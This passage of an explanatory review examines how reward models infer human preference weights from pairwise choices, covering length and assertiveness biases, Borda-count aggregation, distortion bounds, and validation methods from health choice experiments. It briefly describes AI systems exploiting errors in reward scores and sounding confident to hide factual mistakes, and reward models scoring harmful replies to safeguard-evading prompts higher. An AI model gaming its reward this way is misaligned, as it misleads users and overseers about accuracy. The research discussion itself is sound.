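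People whose comments in other conversations asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation of such requests. This held even when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations. The relative importance people gave to the survey's seven attributes did not predict how much they rewarded length.

The median response was only 57 words long, so participants were mostly choosing between a short answer and a very short one. The figure of 5.56 is therefore not evidence of a general taste for long answers. The effect of length was larger when the participant's own message was longer and when the topic was controversial. Later in the conversations, when participants compared two responses from the same model, the effect was only 1.84 points.

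### Confident answers with hidden mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and another group rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. A regression of the quality ratings on the errors showed that refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

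The low weight on factual errors doesn't show that the crowdworkers cared little about facts, because checking a fact takes effort, while a refusal is obvious at a glance. Harmful content had no weight in the regression, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any, which was too few to measure how much people minded it.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. Because the instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made, the researchers themselves checked a sample of the texts. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts.

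Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Together with the experiment, this suggests that a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward confidence partly because raters mistake it for accuracy. The correlation alone could mean that better answers happen to sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which its developer had trained on a lot of human feedback, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They called this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

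### Finding features that nobody listed

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find which features to measure, whereas Chen and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues had to decide in advance. The program converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one list from the other, and looks for a small set of recurring differences. A language model then describes each difference in words, such as "uses emojis". A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the choice, holding length constant.

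Movva and colleagues applied this to seven data sets. In LMArena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, answers that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often, and answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 points more often. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which some annotators looked for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing won 14 points less often. Reddit users favored informal language, while PRISM's participants favored a neutral, formal tone.

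A developer who mixes these data sets will get a weight on refusals that depends on the proportion of each. When Movva and colleagues reversed LMArena labels that favored harmful answers over refusals, a reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37%, with no loss of overall performance.

Whether a data set can measure a preference is a separate question from whether annotators express it there. The PRISM and Community Alignment data sets gave people the same instruction to discuss their values with an AI system. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to produce answers with diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues. If the answers people choose between never differ in how much they stress the environment, comparing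 them can't show whether people care about it.

The discovered features captured about two thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. The remaining third must come from features that the program missed or that can't be described briefly. Movva and colleagues also warn that their features may not cause the choices, though a reward model will learn to reward them either way. Accuracy is the obvious missing attribute. The study excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because its text representations were unlikely to capture correctness. The 19-point advantage of headings and lists may therefore be partly due to better content that tends to accompany them.

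### One score for people who disagree

Even an analyst who recorded every relevant attribute would not know whose weights the reward model had learned. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people without giving the model any record of who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens when the model gives one score to an answer that different people value differently.

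A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons provably ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another answer. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, an answer's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by win rate.

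If everyone has the same utilities and chooses by the logit formula, the answer with the highest win rate is also the one people value most. But when people disagree, a win counts the same whether the winner was slightly better or far better in the chooser's eyes. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 5. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. The reward model's verdict depends on how consistently people choose:

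| How people choose | Share choosing A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the answer they prefer | 60% | 0.41 |
| λ = 3 | 57% | 0.29 |
| λ = 1 | 44% | −0.24 |

When people always pick the answer they prefer, the comparisons don't show how strong their preferences are, and A wins. When λ is 1, people who mildly prefer A often pick B by chance, while people who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. This inconsistency reflects some of the difference in intensity, so B comes out ahead, though by much less than 1.4. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers also record only the majority's choice for each pair. Doing so here would discard even the fact that 40% disagreed.

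*The Sign Estimator*, which proposes another way to pool comparisons, describes the same problem: the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants, even though this greatly harms the few students who need them.

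Calling B better on average again assumes we can compare utility between people. Even someone who accepts such comparisons might not want intensity to decide everything, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence. Borda count is also defensible, since it favors answers many people find acceptable. But a developer who uses it has chosen how to settle disagreements, and the resulting scores are not an average of what people value.

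Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the problem on real data from HH-RLHF. They used reward models to score a safe response and a harmful one to prompts designed to get around an AI system's safeguards. A model trained only on comparisons for harmlessness scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on comparisons for helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. Giving each response a range of possible scores and judging it by the low end cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only slightly.

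### How other answers affect the ranking

Because Borda count is an average over opponents, an answer's score depends on which other answers are in the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people and three answers:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
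| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average utility. If the third makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison and the other two are equally common, the second answer also gets the highest score. If the third makes up 4%, the first answer overtakes the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The problem arises when a model uses one scale for people who disagree, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. This isn't a decoy effect, because people judge each pair without being influenced by the answer left out.

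AI systems often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-copies can change the scores of unrelated answers, so part of an answer's score may reflect how often the system repeated itself.

Borda count can also favor an answer that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones get the highest Borda count. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons if people choose by the logit formula with λ = 1, but 67% if they always pick the summary they prefer. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model, produces the same ranking.

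### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could have delivered to the average utility the trained system delivers. A distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

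In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model of their own. Everyone has the same scale, which they call β but which is the same quantity as λ. If each person provides one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) × (1 + e^−λ) / (1 − e^−λ)

even with unlimited people. The usual method, which picks the answer with the highest Borda count, has a distortion of at most the square of this figure. For large λ, its worst case is at least about λ.

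| λ | Chance of picking the best possible answer over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Take λ = 10, and suppose that 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 95.2% get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other answer. The small group picks A almost every time and the large group picks it slightly less than half of the time, so A wins exactly half of its comparisons overall. The other answers also split evenly against one another. The pooled comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the rest, although its average utility is five times as high.

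Gölz and colleagues found that the usual method can do much worse when developers limit how far training can move a system from its original behavior, as they normally do. Its worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with λ. A reward model fits the most common comparisons best. If most of them involve an answer C, the model may put A and B in the wrong order, because people rarely compared them directly. This error does no harm if the system can give answer C. But if the limit on training rules C out, the system has to choose between A and B using misleading scores.

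An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses win rates instead of scores. It searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without the limit on training.

These bounds describe worst cases, and one experiment suggests that typical losses may be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's actual ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, which means it got about 78% of the utility that the best single mix of coffees would have given it. A method that could serve different groups differently reduced the distortion to 1.08. However, the experiment had only four options, far fewer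 than the answers an AI system could write.

### Hidden types of people

Pooled comparisons can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of readers love long answers and the other half dislike them just as much. Every comparison between a longer and a shorter answer splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. The reward model gives length a weight of zero in both cases. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) use this kind of example to prove that one pairwise comparison per person can't reveal what types of people there are, however many people take part.

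Letting each person choose among three answers can reveal differences in preference that pairwise comparisons hide, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and those features vary enough. Suppose readers see a short, a medium and a long answer. Half of them love length and half dislike it, so each step in length is worth 2 units of scaled utility to the first group and −2 to the second. Together, the two groups choose the short answer 44% of the time, the medium one 12% and the long one 44%. Readers who didn't care about length would choose each a third of the time.

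A menu of three brings back the compromise effect, which could raise the medium answer's share above 12% and make readers seem less divided than they are. Asking each person for two pairwise comparisons avoids this. Someone who picked the longer answer once will probably do so again if they strongly prefer long answers, but not if they chose at random. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types under fairly mild assumptions. Developers who record which annotator made each choice may already have the data they need.

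### When pooled scores are good enough

Defenders of reward models can reply that most comparisons don't look like these examples. If one answer solves the user's problem and the other doesn't, nearly everyone will pick the first, even if their tastes in length or formatting differ. Halpern and colleagues accept that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion within a group can approach 1, where 1 means no loss, when its members share a favorite answer and the limits on training allow the system to give it.

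Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual distributions, pooled scores rank answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Roughly, this means no answer is more divisive than another. The Pell Grant example fails the condition because information about the grants matters enormously to some people and hardly at all to the rest.

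The PRISM data also offer some support for pooling. Chen and colleagues' model, which used one set of weights for everyone, correctly predicted 65.8% of the time which of two responses a person would rate higher. Adding information about the individual raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas using a more flexible pooled model raised it by 1.11.

But Chen and colleagues estimated that people's tastes differed. The estimated weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses. The researchers couldn't tell which ones, because six conversations were too few to estimate anyone's weights reliably.

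Larger samples reduce only random error. With 10,000 comparisons, the weight of 0.66 on length in the worked example would be very precise, but just as wrong about what the raters value.

A developer can therefore probably rely on a reward model to pick the better of two answers that resemble its training data, if raters can judge what matters and mostly agree about it. It also helps if the attributes vary independently, for example if long answers are wrong as often as short ones. Under those conditions, the implicit weights are reasonable estimates of what influenced the raters, though differences in how consistently people choose can still distort the ratios between the weights.

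The risk of inferring the wrong weights is highest when raters can't easily check an important attribute and something visible, such as length or a confident tone, usually accompanies it. It is also high when a minority cares much more than the majority, or when the data combine groups who were following different instructions. Training a system on the resulting scores makes these problems worse, because it pushes the system towards answers unlike the ones people compared. A small error in a weight may hardly matter for ranking two existing answers, but a system trained heavily on the scores will exploit that error in every answer it writes.

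## Checking choice-derived weights against other evidence

A developer who suspects that a reward model has learned the wrong weights has no perfect record of people's values to compare it with. People's self-descriptions, choices and ratings all contain errors, but they tend to go wrong for different reasons. Someone describing their priorities may want to sound responsible, and someone choosing between two answers may miss a false claim. If both measures give similar weights, the most likely explanation is that both reflect what the person cares about. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity.

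Suppose that choice-derived weights and stated weights each correlate .7 with people's true weights, and that their errors are unrelated. The two measures would then correlate .7 × .7 = .49 with each other. But they would also correlate .49 if either one correlated .98 with the true weights and the other .5. Disagreement between the measures therefore shows that at least one of them contains error, but not which one.

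The correlations of .34 to .54 that Cash and Oppenheimer found between stated and choice-derived weights are ambiguous in the same way, and could reflect either poor or quite good self-knowledge. If choice-derived weights had a correlation of .79 with the true weights, as in their simulation, the correlation between stated and true weights would be .43 to .68. If some people weren't choosing in the way the model assumes, and the correlation for choice-derived weights was only .6, the correlation for stated weights would be .57 to .90.

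A third measure can help show how accurate each one is. Suppose people also rate how much each attribute matters, and the correlations are .42 between choices and statements, .48 between choices and ratings, and .56 between statements and ratings. If all the errors are unrelated, the correlations with people's true weights must be .6 for choices, .7 for statements and .8 for ratings, which would make choices the worst of the three measures. But statements and ratings are both self-reports and probably share some errors, which would raise the .56 and make choices look worse than they are. Combining measures that go wrong in different ways is therefore better than collecting several of the same kind.

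### What each check can detect

Testing the weights on new choices of the same kind shows whether the analyst had enough data and avoided overfitting. This test misses any mistake that affects the old and new choices equally. Predicting choices from new menus is a harder test, because wrong weights that happened to predict the old choices often fail when the analyst adds an option, widens an attribute's range or separates two attributes that used to vary together.

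Repeating a comparison shows how stable each person's choices are. If each reader has a 73% chance of picking the answer with the extra fact each time, the probability that a reader makes the same choice twice is 0.73² + 0.27² = 61%. If instead 73 readers in 100 always pick that answer and the rest never do, every reader will make the same choice twice. People who remember their first answer may seem more stable than they are, so the analyst should wait a while before repeating the comparison. Even when a person's choices are stable, they can be the same mistake repeated.

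Stated weights can reveal that someone values an attribute that they couldn't see or that didn't vary among the options. The question asking for these weights should give the attribute's range, and the analyst needs a good measure of the attribute, as the ratings of AI answers in PRISM showed. Response times can add evidence about how strongly people prefer one option. An analyst can also show people their inferred weights and ask whether they endorse them. This is the most direct check on whether people stand by a trade-off, but they may endorse a flattering description or, as in Wu's experiment, defend a choice they never made.

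### Good predictions from wrong weights

Suppose a vaccine is 60% effective and causes mild side effects in three out of ten people. One model gives each percentage point of effectiveness a weight of 0.05 and each person in ten with side effects a weight of −0.5. The vaccine's utility compared with no vaccination is then 60 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Another model uses weights of 0.03 and −0.1, which also give 60 × 0.03 − 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. Both models predict that 82% of people will accept the vaccine.

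If 82% do accept it, the result supports both models equally, although they differ in how much effectiveness would make up for side effects. Their predictions differ only for other vaccines. If effectiveness fell to 30%, the first model would predict 50% acceptance and the second 65%.

### The vaccination studies

The best evidence for choice-derived weights comes from Dutch research on health decisions. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (de Bekker-Grob, Swait and colleagues, 2019) used discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical options that differ in a few attributes. One group of 418 people aged 60 or over made 16 choices, each time picking one of two flu vaccines or no vaccination. The vaccines differed in five attributes, such as effectiveness and the risk of serious side effects. Halfway through, participants said whether they would accept a vaccine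 that matched the description in the official Dutch leaflet, and 61% said yes. The researchers used the 16 choices to predict this answer.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Plain logit | 51.5% |
| Allowing for differences in noise | 49.9% |
| Also allowing for personal characteristics | 81.7% |
| Also allowing for each person's own tendency to refuse | 93.6% |

The percentages are the average probability that each model gave to the answer people chose. A forecaster who gave everyone a 61% chance of accepting would score 0.61² + 0.39² = 52%, and one who predicted that everyone would accept would score 61%. The plain logit model therefore did no better than a forecaster who knew only the overall share of people who accepted. Allowing only for differences in noise didn't help.

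Most of the improvement came from information about the respondents. Their personal characteristics included their general attitude to vaccination and whether they had received a flu vaccine the year before. The last model added a constant for each person, inferred partly from how often they had refused the hypothetical vaccines. In another group, where only eight of the 16 choices allowed refusal, this model scored 88.7%.

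The 93.6% score hardly tests the attribute weights, though it is impressive as a forecast. Everyone saw the same vaccine in the extra question, so the answers couldn't show whether people respond to effectiveness or side effects as the weights imply. It is easy to predict that someone who turned down 16 pairs of vaccines will turn down one more vaccine, without knowing how they would trade one attribute for another. The extra question was also hypothetical and part of the same survey, as De Bekker-Grob and colleagues acknowledge. They describe passing their test as a minimum requirement for predicting real behavior.

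In *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (2020), de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues predicted whether 377 people would get a flu vaccine, then compared the predictions with what people did. They were right for 91% of people. Predicting that everyone would get the vaccine would have been right for only about 65%. Thirteen percent of people acted differently than they had said they would, and interviews with some of them suggested that social support, planning and practical barriers played a part. This is strong evidence that choice experiments can predict a familiar yes-or-no decision.

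Other studies have had less success. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of ten studies. The experiments correctly identified 89% of people who took up a treatment or service, but only 52% of those who didn't. These figures may be too high, because the review counts the hypothetical vaccination question from 2019 as a real choice.

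*Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* (Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues, 2015) compared predictions from a choice experiment with Dutch parents' actual decisions about vaccinating their newborns against hepatitis B. By the review's count, the predictions were right for 80% of 247 parents. Since 84% of the parents had their child vaccinated, predicting vaccination every time would have been more accurate.

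None of the 14 studies in the review tested whether trade-off ratios held outside the experiment. The closest to such a test is a study of hospital choice by Salampessy and colleagues. Their model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but only 21.7% did, and most patients went to nearby hospitals. The experiment may have given quality too much weight relative to distance. Or patients may care about quality as much as the weights implied, but didn't know which hospital was best or went where their doctor sent them. The failed prediction shows that one of the premises behind it is wrong, but we need further evidence to tell which one.

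### Choices against ratings

Swing weighting measures attribute weights more directly. People see each attribute's worst and best levels and rate how much they value moving from one to the other. This avoids the main problem with asking "How important is this to you?", which is that the question doesn't give a range.

In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance* (2024), Veldwijk, Smith and colleagues had 307 lung cancer patients in Italy and Belgium do both tasks, in random order. In one task, patients made 12 choices between two treatments. In the other, they ranked the improvements, gave the top one 100 points automatically and rated the rest from 0 to 100. These are the average weights for the Italian patients:

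| Improvement | From choices | From ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival, from 10% to 40% | 63% | 33% |
| Risk of extreme tiredness, from 60% to 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Hair loss, from complete to none | 8% | 14% |
| Risk of lasting skin problems, from 40% to 10% | 8% | 16% |
| Oral treatment instead of a 24-hour infusion | 5% | 18% |

Patients' choices and ratings both ranked survival first and tiredness second in both countries. This convergent validity means a doctor could rely on these top two ranks with some confidence. The lower ranks differed. In Italy, the way patients received the treatment came last by their choices but third by their ratings. Agreement between the two rankings for the same patient was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

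The trade-off ratios differed far more. Taken at face value, the choices imply that Italian patients would give up about 2 percentage points of five-year survival (30 × 5/63) to have oral treatment instead of a 24-hour infusion, while the ratings imply about 16 (30 × 18/33). A company deciding whether to develop a slightly less effective pill could reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

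Veldwijk and colleagues suspect that the ratings are too even. People may be reluctant to give very low scores to things they care about. If survival has 100 points, the other four improvements would have to average only 15 points each for survival to get 63% of the total. But the weights inferred from choices may also exaggerate the importance of survival. A patient who finds the comparison difficult may pick the treatment with the better survival rate because that choice is the easiest to justify. This would be the prominence effect, which Tversky and colleagues found when people chose between road safety programs.

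In a follow-up, 14 of the Italian patients divided 100 points among the five improvements, and their weights were closer to the ones from choices. Veldwijk and colleagues recommend choices over ratings until there is more evidence. That may be sensible, but having a fixed total could encourage people to put most of their points on one attribute, and 14 patients are too few to settle the matter. Asking patients to choose between a pill and an infusion wouldn't settle it either, because any error that comes from choosing would affect those choices too. Patients' views after experiencing both kinds of treatment would be more independent evidence.

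### When people edit the inferences

Analysts can also let people correct the weights that a program infers from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. In some groups, the program showed three inferences after each choice, such as that the person likes highly emotional films. One of these groups could keep or remove each inference. The program then fitted weights to the person's choices while keeping them close to the inferences the person kept.

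To measure accuracy, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted each of a person's choices from the other 19. They compared the results with those of a model that used the same attributes but ignored the edits.

| What people could do | Change in accuracy on dilemmas | Change in accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Rate it again on five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

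In all four groups, people preferred the profile that took account of their edits. They also rated its predictions as more accurate, even in the film group where keeping or removing inferences had not improved accuracy. People preferred the edited profile about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas.

People may endorse a profile even if it predicts their choices no better, because they like seeing their own corrections or prefer a description that matches how they see themselves. For example, someone who sees themselves as a lover of serious drama might remove the inference that they like silly comedies but keep choosing silly comedies.

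The edits may also be right about something that the 20 choices couldn't test. If hardly any of the pairs differed in historical accuracy, a correct weight on it would barely change the predictions. Or the choices may be poor evidence of what people want. The smoker from the earlier example would endorse a profile describing them as wanting to quit, although one describing them as liking smoking would better predict what they do in the evenings. In that case, lower predictive accuracy might be a sign that the edit was correct.

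The profiles people liked also differed slightly from the ones whose accuracy the researchers reported. The researchers fixed the settings for the displayed profiles in advance, but the accuracy figures come from settings they chose afterwards to predict well. On dilemmas, the displayed profiles relied more heavily on people's edits than the most accurate version did.

People may endorse a profile just because they like their own corrections. To check, researchers could show them several profiles some weeks later without saying which one contained their edits. A better test would be to ask them how much they enjoyed films chosen using each profile. Until someone does this, endorsement is reasonable evidence of how people want an AI system to describe them, but weaker evidence that the weights are correct.

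### Changing how annotators choose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get annotators to choose in the way a model assumes, whereas developers usually try to improve the model. They taught people a delivery game in which players lose 1 point per move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. People then compared short clips of a vehicle driving around.

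Annotators can judge a clip in at least two ways, by adding up its points or by assessing the quality of the decisions. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. In one clip, it picks up two coins in three moves but ends up six moves from the goal. In another, it drives three moves straight toward the goal and ends up two moves away. The first clip earns more points, −1 against −3. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, the first route totals 43 points and the second 45, so the second clip shows better decisions. A developer who assumes that annotators add up the points will misread those who judge the decisions.

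Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of making people follow one standard or the other. Showing the relevant number next to each clip worked for both standards, but developers can do this only if they already know what people want. Training people to calculate the number also brought their choices closer to whichever standard they were taught. When people moved on to a different game, the training still worked for the standard based on adding up points but not for the one based on judging decisions, possibly because that calculation had tired them out.

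The third way was to reword the question. The researchers asked some people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and the rest "Which path do you prefer?" The shifts were small, and only the first wording had a statistically significant effect. Each group had nine people, or ten in the training experiments. When the researchers used the collected choices to learn the game's scoring, the results usually improved, but training people to add up points made the results worse.

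In these experiments, the researchers set the goal and changed how people turned it into choices. Everyone knew that a coin was worth 1 point, so there was a correct scoring to recover, and teaching people a common standard was much like teaching them to read a measuring instrument. People who compare AI answers bring their own values, and a new question may change which of those values they apply. An annotator asked which answer is more useful right now may favor a quick fix, while one asked which answer shows better judgment may favor a careful explanation, without either misunderstanding their own preferences.

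Training annotators could create the weights that their choices are supposed to measure. Suppose annotators would never accept a false claim in exchange for a shorter answer, but a developer trains them to treat avoiding one false claim as worth 200 extra words. Their choices would fit the logit model well and yield a ratio of 200, but that ratio would come from their training. A developer could check whether training has clarified annotators' preferences or replaced them by comparing trained and untrained annotators on other measures, such as which answers they are glad to have received a week later.

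### Giving biased choices less influence

A developer can also leave annotators alone and change how much each choice counts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own scale λ. A language model acting as a judge first estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first number someone saw. The scale is then

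λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which λ is one half, and k controls how steeply λ falls. On the larger of their two data sets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 therefore gets a λ of almost 1, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05.

Suppose three annotators pick a biased answer, each with D = 0.5, and a fourth picks an unbiased one, with D = 0.2. Ordinary training would score the biased answer higher by ln 3, or 1.1. With the adjusted scales, the best fit scores the unbiased answer higher by about 2.5. But if all four pick the biased answer, training will still favor it, because λ never falls below zero and so a suspicious choice always counts slightly in favor of the answer picked. The method therefore needs some unbiased choices to learn from.

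Horter and colleagues simulated the biased choices by taking questions designed to provoke biases, each with a known best answer, and labeling the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The original AI system gave the best answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on these labels reduced this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted scales raised it to 67.6%. Real annotators' mistakes are probably less frequent and harder to recognize. Even in the simulation, the method raised accuracy by more than 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified most reliably, but by at most 1 point for the four it could barely identify.

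The method also lets λ depend on which answer was chosen, whereas λ normally describes how noisy choices are in some situation, whichever option wins. Horter and colleagues tested a λ that depended only on the question, using their smaller data set. The trained system gave the best answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with ordinary training, compared with 54.6% when λ depended on the chosen answer. The improvement therefore came from the judge's opinion about which answer was biased.

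Having a judge correct choices for suspected bias is reasonable when a question has a correct answer, as in a probability problem. It is riskier when people are trading one good thing for another. If the judge treated a liking for long answers as a bias, training would reduce the weight on length even for readers who wanted the detail. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have documented that people choose less rationally. A developer can test the judge by explaining the suspected bias to annotators and asking them to reconsider the flagged choices. If most annotators stand by their choices, the judge is probably mistaking a preference for a bias.

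### Matching the check to the use

How much checking a weight needs depends on how it will be used. A shop can forecast next month's sales with weights that would be useless for calculating compensation.

| Use | What has to be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking options by what people value | People noticed the options and their important attributes. The ranking reflects their values and doesn't depend on the menu. | Repeat the choices later with a different menu. See whether ratings give the same order and whether people endorse it. |
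| Predicting choices | The new options, menus and conditions resemble the old ones, or the model allows for the differences. | Predict real choices that the model has not seen, and compare the accuracy with a simple baseline. |
| Comparing groups | The groups choose equally consistently, or the analyst compares only trade-off ratios. Both groups notice the same attributes. | Repeat comparisons within each group. Find the point at which each person is indifferent, and compare those points across groups. |
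| Setting compensation | People accept trade-offs between the attributes at a stable rate. They noticed both attributes, and neither stands in for something else. | Offer the compensation and see who accepts. Ask for the same trade-off in another way, such as having people fill in the amount. |
| Training a reward model | Raters can judge what matters and mostly agree about it. Visible features such as length don't stand in for hidden ones such as accuracy. | Edit one attribute at a time and score the answers again. Have people compare the trained system's answers after experts have checked the facts. |
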